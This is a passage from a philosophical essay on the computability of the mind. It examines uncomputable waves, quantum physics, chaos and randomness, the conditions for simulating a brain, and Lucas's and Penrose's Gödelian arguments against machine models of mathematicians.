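A stronger challenge to the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis comes from the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards. In 1981 they described a wave that obeys the standard equation for waves in three dimensions but develops from a computable state into an uncomputable one.

This is possible because a wave's later height can depend on the slope of its initial shape. Suppose that a wave starts at rest, and that its initial height *f*(*r*) depends only on the distance *r* from a central point. If the wave travels one metre per second, its height at the centre after *t* seconds is *f*(*t*) + *t* × *f*′(*t*), where *f*′(*t*) is the slope of *f* at a distance of *t* metres. A curve can be computable even though its slope is not, so the later height at the centre can be uncomputable even when the initial height is computable.

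Gandy (1993), in *On the impossibility of using analogue machines to calculate non-computable functions*, explained how to construct such a curve. A machine can list all the programs that eventually halt, in no particular order. If program number *j* is *n*th in the list, we put a smooth step in the curve at distance 1/2<sup>*j*</sup> that raises the curve by no more than 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. To draw the curve to within one part in a million, we need only about the first twenty programs in the list, because the later steps add up to less than that. So the curve is computable. But its slope at distance 1/2<sup>*j*</sup> is 1/4<sup>*j*</sup> if program *j* halts and 0 if it runs forever, so a machine that could compute the slope could solve the halting problem.

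Gandy argued that nobody could use such a curve to solve the halting problem. The millionth program in the list has a step less than 1/2<sup>1,000,000</sup> wide, and a measurement that missed it would wrongly record a slope of 0. To know how precisely to measure, an engineer would need to know how far down the list the relevant programs might be. No computable function provides a limit, and an engineer who knew the limit could run the listing machine that far and wouldn't need the wave. Gandy thought the same reasoning applied to the wave equation and to every other analogue machine proposed for this purpose. He hadn't proved this, and offered it as a challenge to others.

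His argument defends the modest thesis much better than the bold one, because a wave could have an uncomputable future even if nobody could learn anything from it. The important question for the bold thesis is whether waves ever start in a state that leads to such a future, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as open.

In a 2002 reply to Pour-El and Richards, Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved that a machine can compute how a wave develops if it is given the slopes of the starting state as well as the heights. *Computing over the Reals* argues that uncomputability results like Pour-El and Richards's do not immediately refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, and that a better test would be a robust physical system that is hard to simulate. Their wave is not robust, because its uncomputability depends on ever smaller details of its starting state. In a warm brain,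 the random motion of molecules would wipe out almost all of these details.

### Quantum physics

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) uses quantum mechanics to argue for the bold thesis. As far as we know, quantum mechanics applies to everything. Quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and a Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Fox concludes that any function whose values a physical system can produce is computable, even if the system is a black hole.

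This is probably the best positive argument for the bold thesis, but the claim that quantum computers can simulate *every* quantum system is less secure than it sounds. Deutsch asserted it in 1985 without proof. The general rules of quantum mechanics restrict the form that a physical change can take, but they do not determine which changes actually occur. In 1997 Michael Nielsen pointed out that they allow a process that takes the number of any program as input and outputs the value of the halting function. To exclude such processes, Fox must also assume that the interactions found in nature are computable, as all the well-tested ones seem to be.

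Fox acknowledges that physicists do not yet know all the laws of nature. Penrose hopes that the missing theory, which would unite quantum mechanics with gravity, will include uncomputable processes that affect how structures in the brain grow. Gandy considered this suggestion and concluded that uncomputable growth would not emerge from computable laws, so the theory itself would have to include uncomputability, for example in how gravity selects among possible patterns of growth.

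Other results in quantum physics concern a stronger thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of a system's behaviour. Toby Cubitt and colleagues have proved that no algorithm can decide, for every material in a certain class of models, whether it has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt admits that the models are somewhat artificial. Even a universal Turing machine has uncomputable aspects in this sense, because no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether it will halt. Similarly, there might be no algorithm for determining whether an immortal person would ever change their mind about some question, even if a machine could compute each of their responses as they occurred, which is all the computability claim requires.

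### Chaos

Mathematicians call a system chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, as they might in Turing's example of the electron and the avalanche. Many people think chaos is an obstacle to simulating the brain, and Piccinini notes that approximations of chaotic systems soon diverge from the systems' behavior.

For example, suppose we start with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step double it and drop any whole part. In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right, so 0.1011 becomes 1.011, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.011. Each step therefore deletes the first digit after the point. If we know only the first 20 digits of the starting number, we know nothing about the result after 20 steps.

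The function from starting numbers to later numbers is still computable. A machine can calculate the first 20 digits of the result after 1,000 steps by taking the first 1,020 digits of the starting number and deleting the first 1,000. In a typical chaotic system, we can calculate how much precision we need but cannot measure the starting state that precisely, so chaos limits prediction without making the function uncomputable. In Gandy's example, by contrast, no computable function gives the precision needed.

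Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a related objection. They accept that the brain is entirely physical. But they argue that to simulate one, we would need the equation for how it changes and the initial quantum state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, along with the environment it constantly interacts with. They think nobody could ever obtain these.

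Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody will ever simulate a particular brain particle by particle. But they add that processes nobody can model mathematically are not computable. That does not follow, because a function can be computable even if nobody knows which machine computes it. They also say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, so their argument does not refute the claim that the brain's functions are computable.

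They also object that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history and could not predict an open environment. This is true, but the computability claim is about how a person responds to each input, and does not require predicting which inputs will arrive.

### Randomness

Chance is a more serious problem for the bold thesis than chaos. We can turn the behavior of a radioactive sample into a sequence by writing 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If the decays are truly random and the process continues forever, the sequence is almost certainly uncomputable.

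The proof is easiest for a fair coin. The probability that the first 20 tosses match a given sequence is about one in a million, and it halves with every further toss, so the probability of matching the sequence forever is zero. Since we can list all the programs, we can list all the computable sequences. The probability of matching at least one sequence on the list is at most the sum of the probabilities of matching each one, which is zero. The coin therefore produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one.

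So if nature contains real randomness, the bold thesis is false when we take it to cover every outcome. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing is really random, and this argument fails.

But a device that produces an uncomputable sequence does not necessarily let us compute anything new, because "doing more is not the same as computing more" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The coin has no input for us to choose and follows no rule we could state in advance, and tossing it again would give a different sequence.

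In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro published a precise version of this point. Suppose that a machine tosses a fair coin while it works and, for every input, has a probability of more than one half of giving the right answer. An ordinary Turing machine can find the same answers without a coin:

1. It works out what the first machine would do for every possible sequence of one toss, then of two tosses, then of three, and so on.
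2. At each stage, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each answer. If 5 of the 8 sequences of three tosses lead to "yes", then "yes" has a total of 5/8.
3. When the total for some answer passes one half, it prints that answer.

The right answer's total probability must eventually pass one half, and no other answer's can. The same method works for a biased coin, provided the probability of heads is a computable number.

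A coin could help a machine compute an uncomputable function if the coin's probability of heads were itself uncomputable. Suppose that probability is a decimal such as 0.3773…, with a 7 in each place where the corresponding program halts and a 3 where it runs forever. By tossing the coin many times and counting heads, the machine could work out the digits and so solve the halting problem with a high probability of being right.

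This would be extremely slow. Finding the first digit with near certainty would take about 70 tosses, and each further digit would take a hundred times as many as the one before. At a thousand tosses a second, finding the tenth digit would take more than two billion years, and the bias would have to stay constant to many decimal places throughout. We have no reason to believe that neurons have such a bias, and even if they did, a brain could not learn much from it.

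### Matching a brain's probabilities

If chance affects what people do, a machine could at best compute the probabilities of a person's responses, as in Turing's example of the differential analyser. Is that enough to make the brain's functions computable?

According to *Simulation Quantization* (2014), matching a system's distribution of outputs for each input is enough for what Deutsch called "perfect" simulation, whatever goes on inside the simulating machine. Szudzik (2012), in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, likewise counts radioactive decay as having a computable model, even though some histories the model allows are uncomputable sequences. Piccinini is stricter, saying that a computation can only indicate the possible paths of a random system, not which one the system will follow, and that strictly speaking this is not an approximation of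 the system.

Piccinini's standard is reasonable if we want to predict what a particular person will do, but it is too strict if we want to know what the person is able to do. Suppose you ask a friend to name a playing card, and a random event in their brain leads them to say "queen of hearts". A machine that names each card with the same probability as your friend might say "seven of clubs". Your friend might have said that too if the random event had gone differently, and nothing about their mind made the queen the correct answer.

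But the machine must match more than the overall frequency of each answer. If you ask your friend five minutes later which card it was, your friend will say "the queen of hearts". A machine that chose every reply independently might name a different card. So the machine needs the probability of each reply *given* everything that has happened so far, including its own earlier replies.

It would be hard to check whether a machine had the right probabilities. We can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly, but nobody can put a person back into exactly the same state a thousand times to see how often each reply occurs. Evidence that the probabilities are computable would have to come mostly from theories of how brains work, and ultimately from physics.

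### Three conditions for brain simulation

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, ask what would have to be true for a computer to have mental states because it simulates a brain. They identify three conditions:

1. In-principle computability: a Turing machine could in principle simulate the brain's relevant processes.
2. Tractability: a computer that we could physically build could do this with realistic amounts of time and memory.
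3. Functional preservation: the simulation keeps whatever organisation mental states depend on.

The computability claim needs only in-principle computability. Chandaria and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question, but say the mainstream view is that it holds. The main evidence is that the brain seems to work like an ordinary, non-quantum system. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that delicate quantum states in the brain would last between 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Neural processes take at least ten billion times longer, between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Penrose's collaborator Stuart Hameroff and others dispute the calculation. Some researchers report quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, but these reports remain controversial.

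Tegmark's calculation is also relevant to whether a brain could be simulated in practice. To describe 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two basic states, an ordinary computer may need 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on quantum states of this kind, the brain's functions could be computable even though no ordinary computer could simulate the brain in detail. If Tegmark is right, simulating a brain would still be an enormous task, but the computer would not need to keep track of such states.

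A simulation could fail to preserve the brain's functional organisation even if it were perfect in every other respect. Block's lookup table would reproduce a person's replies without being organised anything like a brain. A more detailed simulation would preserve more, but whether it would preserve enough to have a mind depends on what mental states are, and we cannot learn that from whether the brain's functions are computable.

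### Stomachs and weather

Suppose the bold thesis is true, perhaps in the form of the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis with probabilities allowed. Piccinini thinks this would be a "Pyrrhic victory" for computationalists, because the behaviour of stomachs, the weather and the solar system would be computable too. Computationalists want to explain how people reason and understand language by describing something that brains do and stomachs do not, and a property that every physical system has cannot provide that explanation.

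If stomachs and storms compute as well, saying that the brain computes tells us nothing in particular about the brain. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* similarly objects that treating any physical process as a computation "demolishes the very distinctness of the notion of computability". Saying that stomachs and storms compute also confuses being computable with being a computer. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) rejects the idea that the universe is a giant computer, partly because nobody can say what hardware it would run on, but points out that the universe could still be computable.

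Piccinini's objection does not affect the computability claim, which was not meant to distinguish minds from other things. If the bold thesis is true, the functions of human intelligence are computable for the same reason that digestion is. A computationalist who wants to show that the brain is more like a calculator than a stomach needs evidence about how the brain works.

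## Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematicians exceed any machine

Nothing in well-tested physics requires the brain to do anything uncomputable, but some philosophers and mathematicians have used logic to argue that people do something uncomputable. They start from Gödel's 1931 theorem, which implies that any machine that proves theorems of arithmetic without ever contradicting itself cannot prove some truths of arithmetic. If mathematicians can recognize the truths that each machine cannot prove, no machine can do everything that mathematicians do, and the computability claim is false.

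### What Gödel proved

A formal system has a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The axioms and rules must be exact enough for a machine to check whether a supposed proof follows them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms include simple facts about zero, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every whole number has it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

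Take any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic. The argument goes as follows:

1. Give every formula and every proof in S a code number. Checking whether one number is the code of a proof of a given formula is then a calculation, which S can carry out.
2. Construct a formula G about whole numbers that is true if, and only if, S contains no proof of G. Gödel showed how to do this for any such system.
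3. Suppose that S does contain a proof of G. A calculation confirms this, so S can prove that the proof exists. But S can also prove that if such a proof exists, G is false. S therefore proves both G and its negation, and is inconsistent.
4. So if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, which means that G is true.

Logicians call G the Gödel sentence of S. Gödel's second theorem follows because we can formalize this reasoning in S, so S can prove "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if S is consistent. A consistent S therefore cannot prove its own consistency, at least when we express consistency in the standard way.

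### Machines as formal systems

Given a formal system, we can build a machine that prints all the system's theorems. The machine goes through every string of symbols in order of length, checks whether the string is a proof, and prints the last line if it is.

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) explained in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that we can also represent a machine as a formal system. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If we write each assumption as an axiom and each operation as a rule, a record of what the machine does is a formal proof. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to every machine that prints statements of arithmetic, provided the machine is consistent and can prove enough arithmetic.

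According to Sieg, Gödel credited Turing with making the theorem this general. Before Turing's work, nobody had adequately defined "formal system", because nobody had said exactly what a purely mechanical rule is.

### Gödel's disjunction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, Gödel himself argued only that at least one of two claims must be true in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture. Either the human mind, even in pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that an ideal mathematician could never settle them by any proof, in any system. Gödel's examples would be Diophantine problems, which ask about whole-number solutions to equations.

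The ideal mathematician has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. In 1983 the philosopher David Boyer objected that the output of any actual human mind is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. He is right, since a lookup table could store everything a person produces in a lifetime. Lucas replied that the question is what a living person *could* do, and Lucas's argument makes sense only if that is the question.

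To prove the disjunction, suppose that everything the ideal mathematician can prove is true, and that some machine prints exactly those statements. The machine is consistent, because truths cannot contradict one another, so it never prints its own Gödel sentence, which is true. It never prints the negation either, because that is false. The ideal mathematician can therefore neither prove nor refute the sentence, which makes deciding it an absolutely unsolvable problem. So either no machine matches the mathematician, or there is an absolutely unsolvable problem, or both.

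Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, emphasizes that Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact" that either the mind surpasses any machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, but did not think he had established either half of this disjunction. Gödel was nonetheless convinced that the mind surpasses machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. On the second point he agreed with the mathematician David Hilbert, who had declared that there is nothing in mathematics we cannot come to know.

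Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, calls Hilbert's attitude "rationalistic optimism" and points out that Gödel's theorem shows that the mind is not a machine only if we add this optimism as a premise. Some evidence for this optimism is that mathematicians can often settle in one system what they cannot settle in another. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, for example, but second-order arithmetic, which also allows reasoning about sets of numbers, can. Third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, describes how this continues through ever stronger systems. But a proof in a stronger system should convince us only if we have reason to accept its axioms, and nothing guarantees that people will always recognize the right axioms.

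### Lucas's game

Lucas claimed to do without this optimism. His argument has four steps:

1. Any machine that could be a model of the mind corresponds to a formal system that includes simple arithmetic.
2. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
4. So there is something the person can do that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

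Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by specifying a machine. Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence as a new axiom, but this produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. The mechanist can also add a procedure that generates Gödel sentences endlessly, but a finite rule still describes the enlarged machine, so that machine also has a Gödel sentence.

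Turing had already remarked that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas accepts this but thinks it irrelevant. He claims only that no mind is the same as any machine, not that minds are better than machines, so he needs just one difference in each case.

C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Whiteley's point was that people have limitations like those of machines. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence, but this does not prove that Lucas is a machine and the rest of us are not. An outsider can easily see what someone else cannot consistently assert. If Lucas were a machine, the relevant Gödel sentence would be his own, so he needs to show that a person could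 recognize the truth of their own Gödel sentence.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

When Lucas first presented the argument in a Princeton bar, Putnam objected that Gödel's proof shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, Lucas must know that the system is consistent. If he is the machine, Gödel's second theorem prevents him from proving this.

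One of Lucas's replies is that we can establish a system's consistency by reasoning from outside it. In 1936 the logician Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic, using a form of induction that goes beyond it. But a machine could use Gentzen's principles too. His proof shows that mathematicians are not confined to Peano arithmetic, which a mechanist can accept. It does not show that a person can step outside *all* of their own methods at once, as Lucas's reply requires.

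*The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003) replies with a dilemma. We ask the mechanist whether the proposed machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5, so it is no model of a mind. If it cannot, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, and we then know that its Gödel sentence is true.

The dilemma works only if the mechanist can say whether the machine is consistent. The mechanist might not know, and no program can sort all the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones. Lucas thinks a mechanist who cannot vouch for the machine's consistency has failed to make a case. That may be fair in a debate, but a person could be a consistent machine even if nobody could vouch for it.

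Putnam later accused Lucas of confusing two statements. One is the everyday belief that mathematicians' methods do not lead to contradictions. The other is an enormously complicated statement about numbers, which we would get by applying Gödel's method to a complete formal description of those methods. Lucas denied confusing them and replied that they are connected. They are, but we can infer one from the other only if we know that the description is of our own methods.

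Consistency is also weaker than Lucas supposed in 1961, when he wrote that a consistent system proves only truths. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a system that proves a falsehood but is still consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom. This mistake does not affect his argument, because step 2 needs only consistency. But as Cheng notes, we must assume something stronger than consistency to keep adding consistency statements to a system forever without contradiction.

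*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the usual formula for consistency is stronger than consistency itself requires, and that Peano arithmetic can verify in a different way that its own derivations are free of contradiction. It concludes that the supposed "blind spot" of machines does not prevent theorem-proving programs from verifying themselves. If this is right, it undermines the claim that machines cannot establish their own consistency at all. It does not completely answer Lucas, however, because the machine still cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and he needs only one difference between minds and machines.

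### Inconsistent people

People may be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem would then not apply to them, since an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answers that our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", because we withdraw them when we notice them and do not go on to believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that a person accepts everything, but it does not rule out a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Mathematicians relied on the natural idea that every property defines a set until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. Some logicians also study paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. A person who reasoned this way could be inconsistent without believing everything.

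Lucas also considers a machine that, whenever it has proved both a statement and its negation, compares the two proofs and rejects the longer one. He objects that this would be arbitrary and irrational, because a rule of inference valid in one argument must be valid in others. But people might reason this way even if they should not. His objection also does not rule out machines that correct themselves in less arbitrary ways.

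### A machine we could not recognize

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that step 3 requires us to understand the machine's program as well as Gödel's proof. We can't construct a machine's Gödel sentence unless we know its program and understand it well. The program that a human mind follows might be too complicated for any person to understand. In that case, we would be machines that could not find our own Gödel sentences.

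Lucas replied that he could get help from all the world's mathematicians, and from computers. He added that if he is a machine, he must be a particular one, so it must in principle be possible to know which. This does not follow, because every whole number has a definite last digit, yet a person may have no way of finding it out. Gödel made much the same concession in a 1972 note to Wang, which Copeland quotes. He wrote that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by observation, although they could never *prove* that it was equivalent or that it printed only truths.

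A result by the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski, which Cheng presents, raises a further difficulty for Lucas. Suppose Lucas plays his game by a fixed rule that a program could follow, and that for every consistent machine the rule gives him a statement that the machine does not print. Collect all the statements that the rule ever gives. If they were consistent with one another, a consistent machine could print exactly those statements. The rule would then have to give a statement that this machine does not print, which is impossible because the machine prints everything the rule gives. So the statements are inconsistent with one another, and anyone who played the game against every machine by such a rule would end up inconsistent.

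Lucas responds by denying that he follows a rule. To keep strengthening a system beyond every finite stage, he needs names for the later stages, and no algorithm provides them all. Lucas thinks people can be confident of inventing new names by ingenuity when the old ones run out. Perhaps they can, but this assumes that human ingenuity will always succeed where every algorithm eventually fails, which is very close to the conclusion he set out to prove.

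### Penrose's arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the whole community of mathematicians and based it on Turing's work on halting.

Suppose that a program A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that programs run forever. Given a program and an input, A halts only when it has established that the program never halts on that input. We can then build a program *q* that takes any program *p*, uses A to examine whether *p* runs forever on its own table, and halts if and only if A does. If *q* halts on its own table, A has wrongly concluded that it runs forever. So if A is sound, meaning that it makes no mistakes, *q* runs forever on its own table and A never establishes this. But we have just established it, so A does not contain all our methods.

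Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm". This is more careful than Lucas's conclusion, and a computationalist can accept it, because mathematicians might be using an unsound algorithm or a sound one whose soundness they cannot know. Penrose rejects both possibilities, but the argument about A doesn't rule out either.

His second argument, in the 1994 book, tries to remove the need to know independently that the algorithm is sound. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, outlines an argument close to it. In terms of an imaginary mathematician called Maria, it runs roughly like this:

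1. Maria supposes, for the sake of argument, that her methods are exactly those of a machine F.
2. She is convinced that her methods are sound. On this supposition, F is therefore sound too.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "Maria's methods are those of F". On the supposition, the axiom is true, so F′ is sound and its Gödel sentence is true.
4. So Maria can establish the Gödel sentence of F′ on the supposition that she is F.
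5. But F′ can prove everything Maria can establish on that supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. This is a contradiction, so Maria's methods are not those of F.

Maria no longer needs to inspect F to see whether it is sound, because she relies on her confidence in her own soundness. But that confidence leads to a contradiction even without F, as the sentence "Maria cannot establish this sentence" shows. If she establishes it, it is false and her methods are unsound. So if her methods are sound, she cannot establish it, which makes it true. But if she *knows* that her methods are sound, she can follow this reasoning and establish the sentence. This contradiction arises without assuming that Maria is a machine. The contradiction in step 6 is therefore weak evidence against her being F, because her claim to know her own soundness may be what produces it.

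The logician Richard Montague and others proved formal versions of this paradox, so any exact version of Penrose's argument must restrict how Maria can reason about truth and about herself. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern shows that no consistent theory can formalize the argument in a straightforward way. Stern also constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but finds the resulting argument intuitively implausible.

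### What the principles of proof and knowledge imply

Koellner makes explicit the assumptions about the ideal mathematician that participants in this dispute often leave vague. The assumptions are that whatever this mathematician can know is true, that she can know anything that follows logically from what she knows, and that if she can know something, she can know that she can know it. With the usual axioms of arithmetic and of truth, these assumptions form a system called EA<sub>T</sub>.

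In this system the logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction, so Gödel was right to call it an established fact, given these assumptions. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also examined three claims about machines that print exactly the statements of arithmetic the ideal mathematician can know:

| Claim | Can it be true, given the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches her | Yes (Reinhardt) |
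| She can know that some machine matches her | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that she can know matches her | No (Reinhardt) |

Someone can know that one of a thousand lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. Similarly, the ideal mathematician could know that she is a machine without knowing which machine she is. This supports Benacerraf's objection and means that Lucas's conclusion does not follow from these assumptions, which Koellner thinks include everything Lucas and his allies relied on.

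Penrose's second argument needs a more flexible notion of truth, which can apply to statements about truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests the argument in DTK, a system with such a notion. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument fails in it. DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses machines, and the same is true of the claim that absolutely unsolvable problems exist. Koellner suggests that these two claims may themselves be absolutely unsolvable, if they are definite enough to be true or false.

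These results limit what we can prove about the mind from general principles about proof, truth and knowledge. They don't prevent us from learning about it in other ways, such as by studying brains.

### Turing's fallible machines

Turing discussed this line of argument in 1950, before Lucas published it, and called it the Mathematical Objection. He answered in part that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of such limitations. But he thought the objection deserved a fuller reply.

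Turing replied to this argument in lectures and reports between 1947 and about 1951. Gödel's theorem applies to a machine that never gives a wrong answer. A mathematician who is stuck looks for new methods of proof, and Turing described the danger of making mistakes as "an unavoidable corollary" of the power to find new methods. He wanted machines to learn in the same way, by altering their own instructions. After enough changes, a machine would be following a different set of instructions and would have a different Gödel sentence.

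In what Copeland calls the "multi-machine" picture, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage, but to different ones at different stages. If Lucas finds a sentence that the mind cannot prove today, the mind may be able to prove it tomorrow, and we have no reason to deny that the mind was a machine on both days.

Copeland traces this picture to letters Turing wrote to Newman around 1940, in which intuition selects a machine and the machine produces the proofs. Copeland finds no evidence for Hodges's belief that Turing later abandoned his early ideas about intuition, and thinks that Turing's work on learning developed them.

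But if the change of methods follows a rule, a single machine can do the work of the whole series, as in Wang's example of a mind that develops in a computable way. Lucas made a similar reply to the logician Hartley Rogers, who had imagined a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas argued that once rules govern what the machine accepts and drops, we can find a Gödel sentence for the whole process.

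Lucas overlooked the effect of retracting statements. A machine could go through all Diophantine equations, announcing at first that each has no solution. It could keep testing sets of whole numbers in each equation and withdraw an announcement when it finds a solution. The announcements it never withdraws are exactly the true ones. No ordinary machine can print a list of just the equations without solutions, so the usual form of Gödel's theorem does not apply to this machine's final announcements. However, an observer can never be sure that an announcement is final.

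Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, proves that if such a machine's final verdicts include Peano arithmetic and satisfy a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, they leave out some true statement of arithmetic. Savelyev applies this to the arithmetical statements humanity would eventually settle on if it continued forever and corrected its errors. If those statements meet the condition, then either the human brain contains uncomputable processes or there is a truth of arithmetic that humanity will never prove.

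Turing's machines escape Lucas's argument, but they still have limits. To apply his argument to one, Lucas would have to know that its final verdicts will be consistent, and watching the machine would not tell him which verdicts are final. Turing needed only to show that mathematicians might have the same limits, and he never claimed that machines could settle everything.

Copeland argues that if rationalistic optimism is true, the sequence of new methods that an ideal mathematical community would produce is uncomputable, because otherwise a single machine could generate all the methods and settle every question of arithmetic. Turing wanted learning machines to contain a random element, and Copeland suggests that Turing might have named randomness as the source of any uncomputability. Randomness could make the sequence of methods uncomputable, as it can a sequence of coin tosses. But a fair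 coin does not let a machine reliably settle any question that an ordinary machine cannot, so chance of this kind would not make rationalistic optimism true, and nobody has identified another source of new methods that would.

### Savelyev's prisoner

In a 2018 paper, Savelyev tries to reach a conclusion like Penrose's from a weaker assumption, without using Gödel's theorem. In the central thought experiment, a prisoner, S, is alone in a room with a very fast computer. An experimenter gives S a program meant to predict what S will do with the computer's help, and how long it will take. S must run one computation equivalent to the prediction and then print a whole number. If S proves the prediction wrong, S goes free.

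The obvious plan is to run the program, read the predicted number and print the next one. But the program has to predict what S will do after running the program, so it might never finish. S therefore reasons as follows:

1. If the computation I choose produced a number in time, I would print a different number, and the prediction would be wrong.
2. So if the program is correct, the computation produces nothing before I stop waiting.
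3. The program must therefore predict whatever I would print after waiting and getting nothing.
4. That is a much shorter calculation, so I will run it instead and print a different number.

If even this calculation takes too long, S prints any number at once. The predicted time will then be wrong, because the computer is so much faster than S. Savelyev proves that if S reasons like this and every relevant process in S is computable, then S is not sound in the choice of computation. Savelyev concludes that human beings either have uncomputable thought processes or reason in a fundamentally unsound way, and rejects the second possibility.

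The assumption that S is sound is weaker than the one Lucas makes, because it concerns only which computation S chooses. But suppose we put a robot in the room, program it to reason exactly as S does, and give it a correct copy of its own program. The robot will be as confident as S, but it cannot prove a correct prediction wrong, so its reasoning must contain an error. To conclude that a person would succeed, we would need to know that the person's confidence is better founded than the robot's, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Savelyev defends the person's confidence by pointing out that we trust mathematics with our lives. But someone can be reliable about bridges and prime numbers and still be wrong about their own behaviour in a puzzle designed to defeat them.

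The same example suggests that Savelyev's alternative is too stark, because the robot's mistake about itself would not mean that its arithmetic was inconsistent. Savelyev (2022) also raises a general doubt about Penrose's argument, which is that a procedure made up entirely of computable steps cannot show that it is itself uncomputable. This seems to count against the prisoner too, because a programmer could write down each step that S takes.

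### What a successful argument would show

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the Gödelian argument as an objection about input-output mappings, or functions. If the argument worked, the function from statements of arithmetic to an ideal mathematician's verdicts would be uncomputable. The claim that the functions of human intelligence must be computable would then be false, except in the trivial sense that a lookup table could reproduce the inputs and outputs of any finite life. Any version of computationalism that limits thinking to what Turing machines do would also be false.

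Even if mathematicians could exceed any machine, it would not follow that the mind is not a mechanism. Gödel thought that if the mind surpasses every finite machine, its working cannot be reduced to that of the brain, because he assumed that the brain is "to all appearances" a finite machine. Penrose rejects this assumption and looks for uncomputable physical processes in the brain. Lucas claimed to have refuted mechanism, but he counted something as a machine only if its operations follow definite rules or make random choices among a fixed set of options. He allowed that people might one day build a device out of "valves and relays" that could answer Gödelian questions, and said that we should then call it a mind and not a machine. A philosopher who uses "mechanism" more widely could accept his whole argument and still look for a mechanism that explains the mind.

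However, the argument may exclude more than Penrose wants. He conceded in 1994 that it works almost unchanged against Turing's oracle machines, which can consult a source of uncomputable answers. He suggested that the mind might differ from every such machine without being as powerful as any of them. Copeland objects that, whatever problems the mind can solve, some oracle machine can solve exactly those problems, and the argument applies again. An argument that rules out every machine, however powerful, probably depends less on the limits of computation than on the difficulty any reasoner has in certifying its own soundness. If so, a mechanism of any kind could escape the argument as a Turing machine can, by being sound without our being able to know it.

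## Machines that would compute uncomputable functions

The mind could be a machine without its functions all being computable, unless every machine carries out only computable functions. Logicians have described several imaginary machines that would perform hypercomputation, meaning that they would compute uncomputable functions. If the mind worked like one of them, it would be a machine, and in a wide sense it would compute, but some of its functions would be uncomputable.

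### Turing's O-machines

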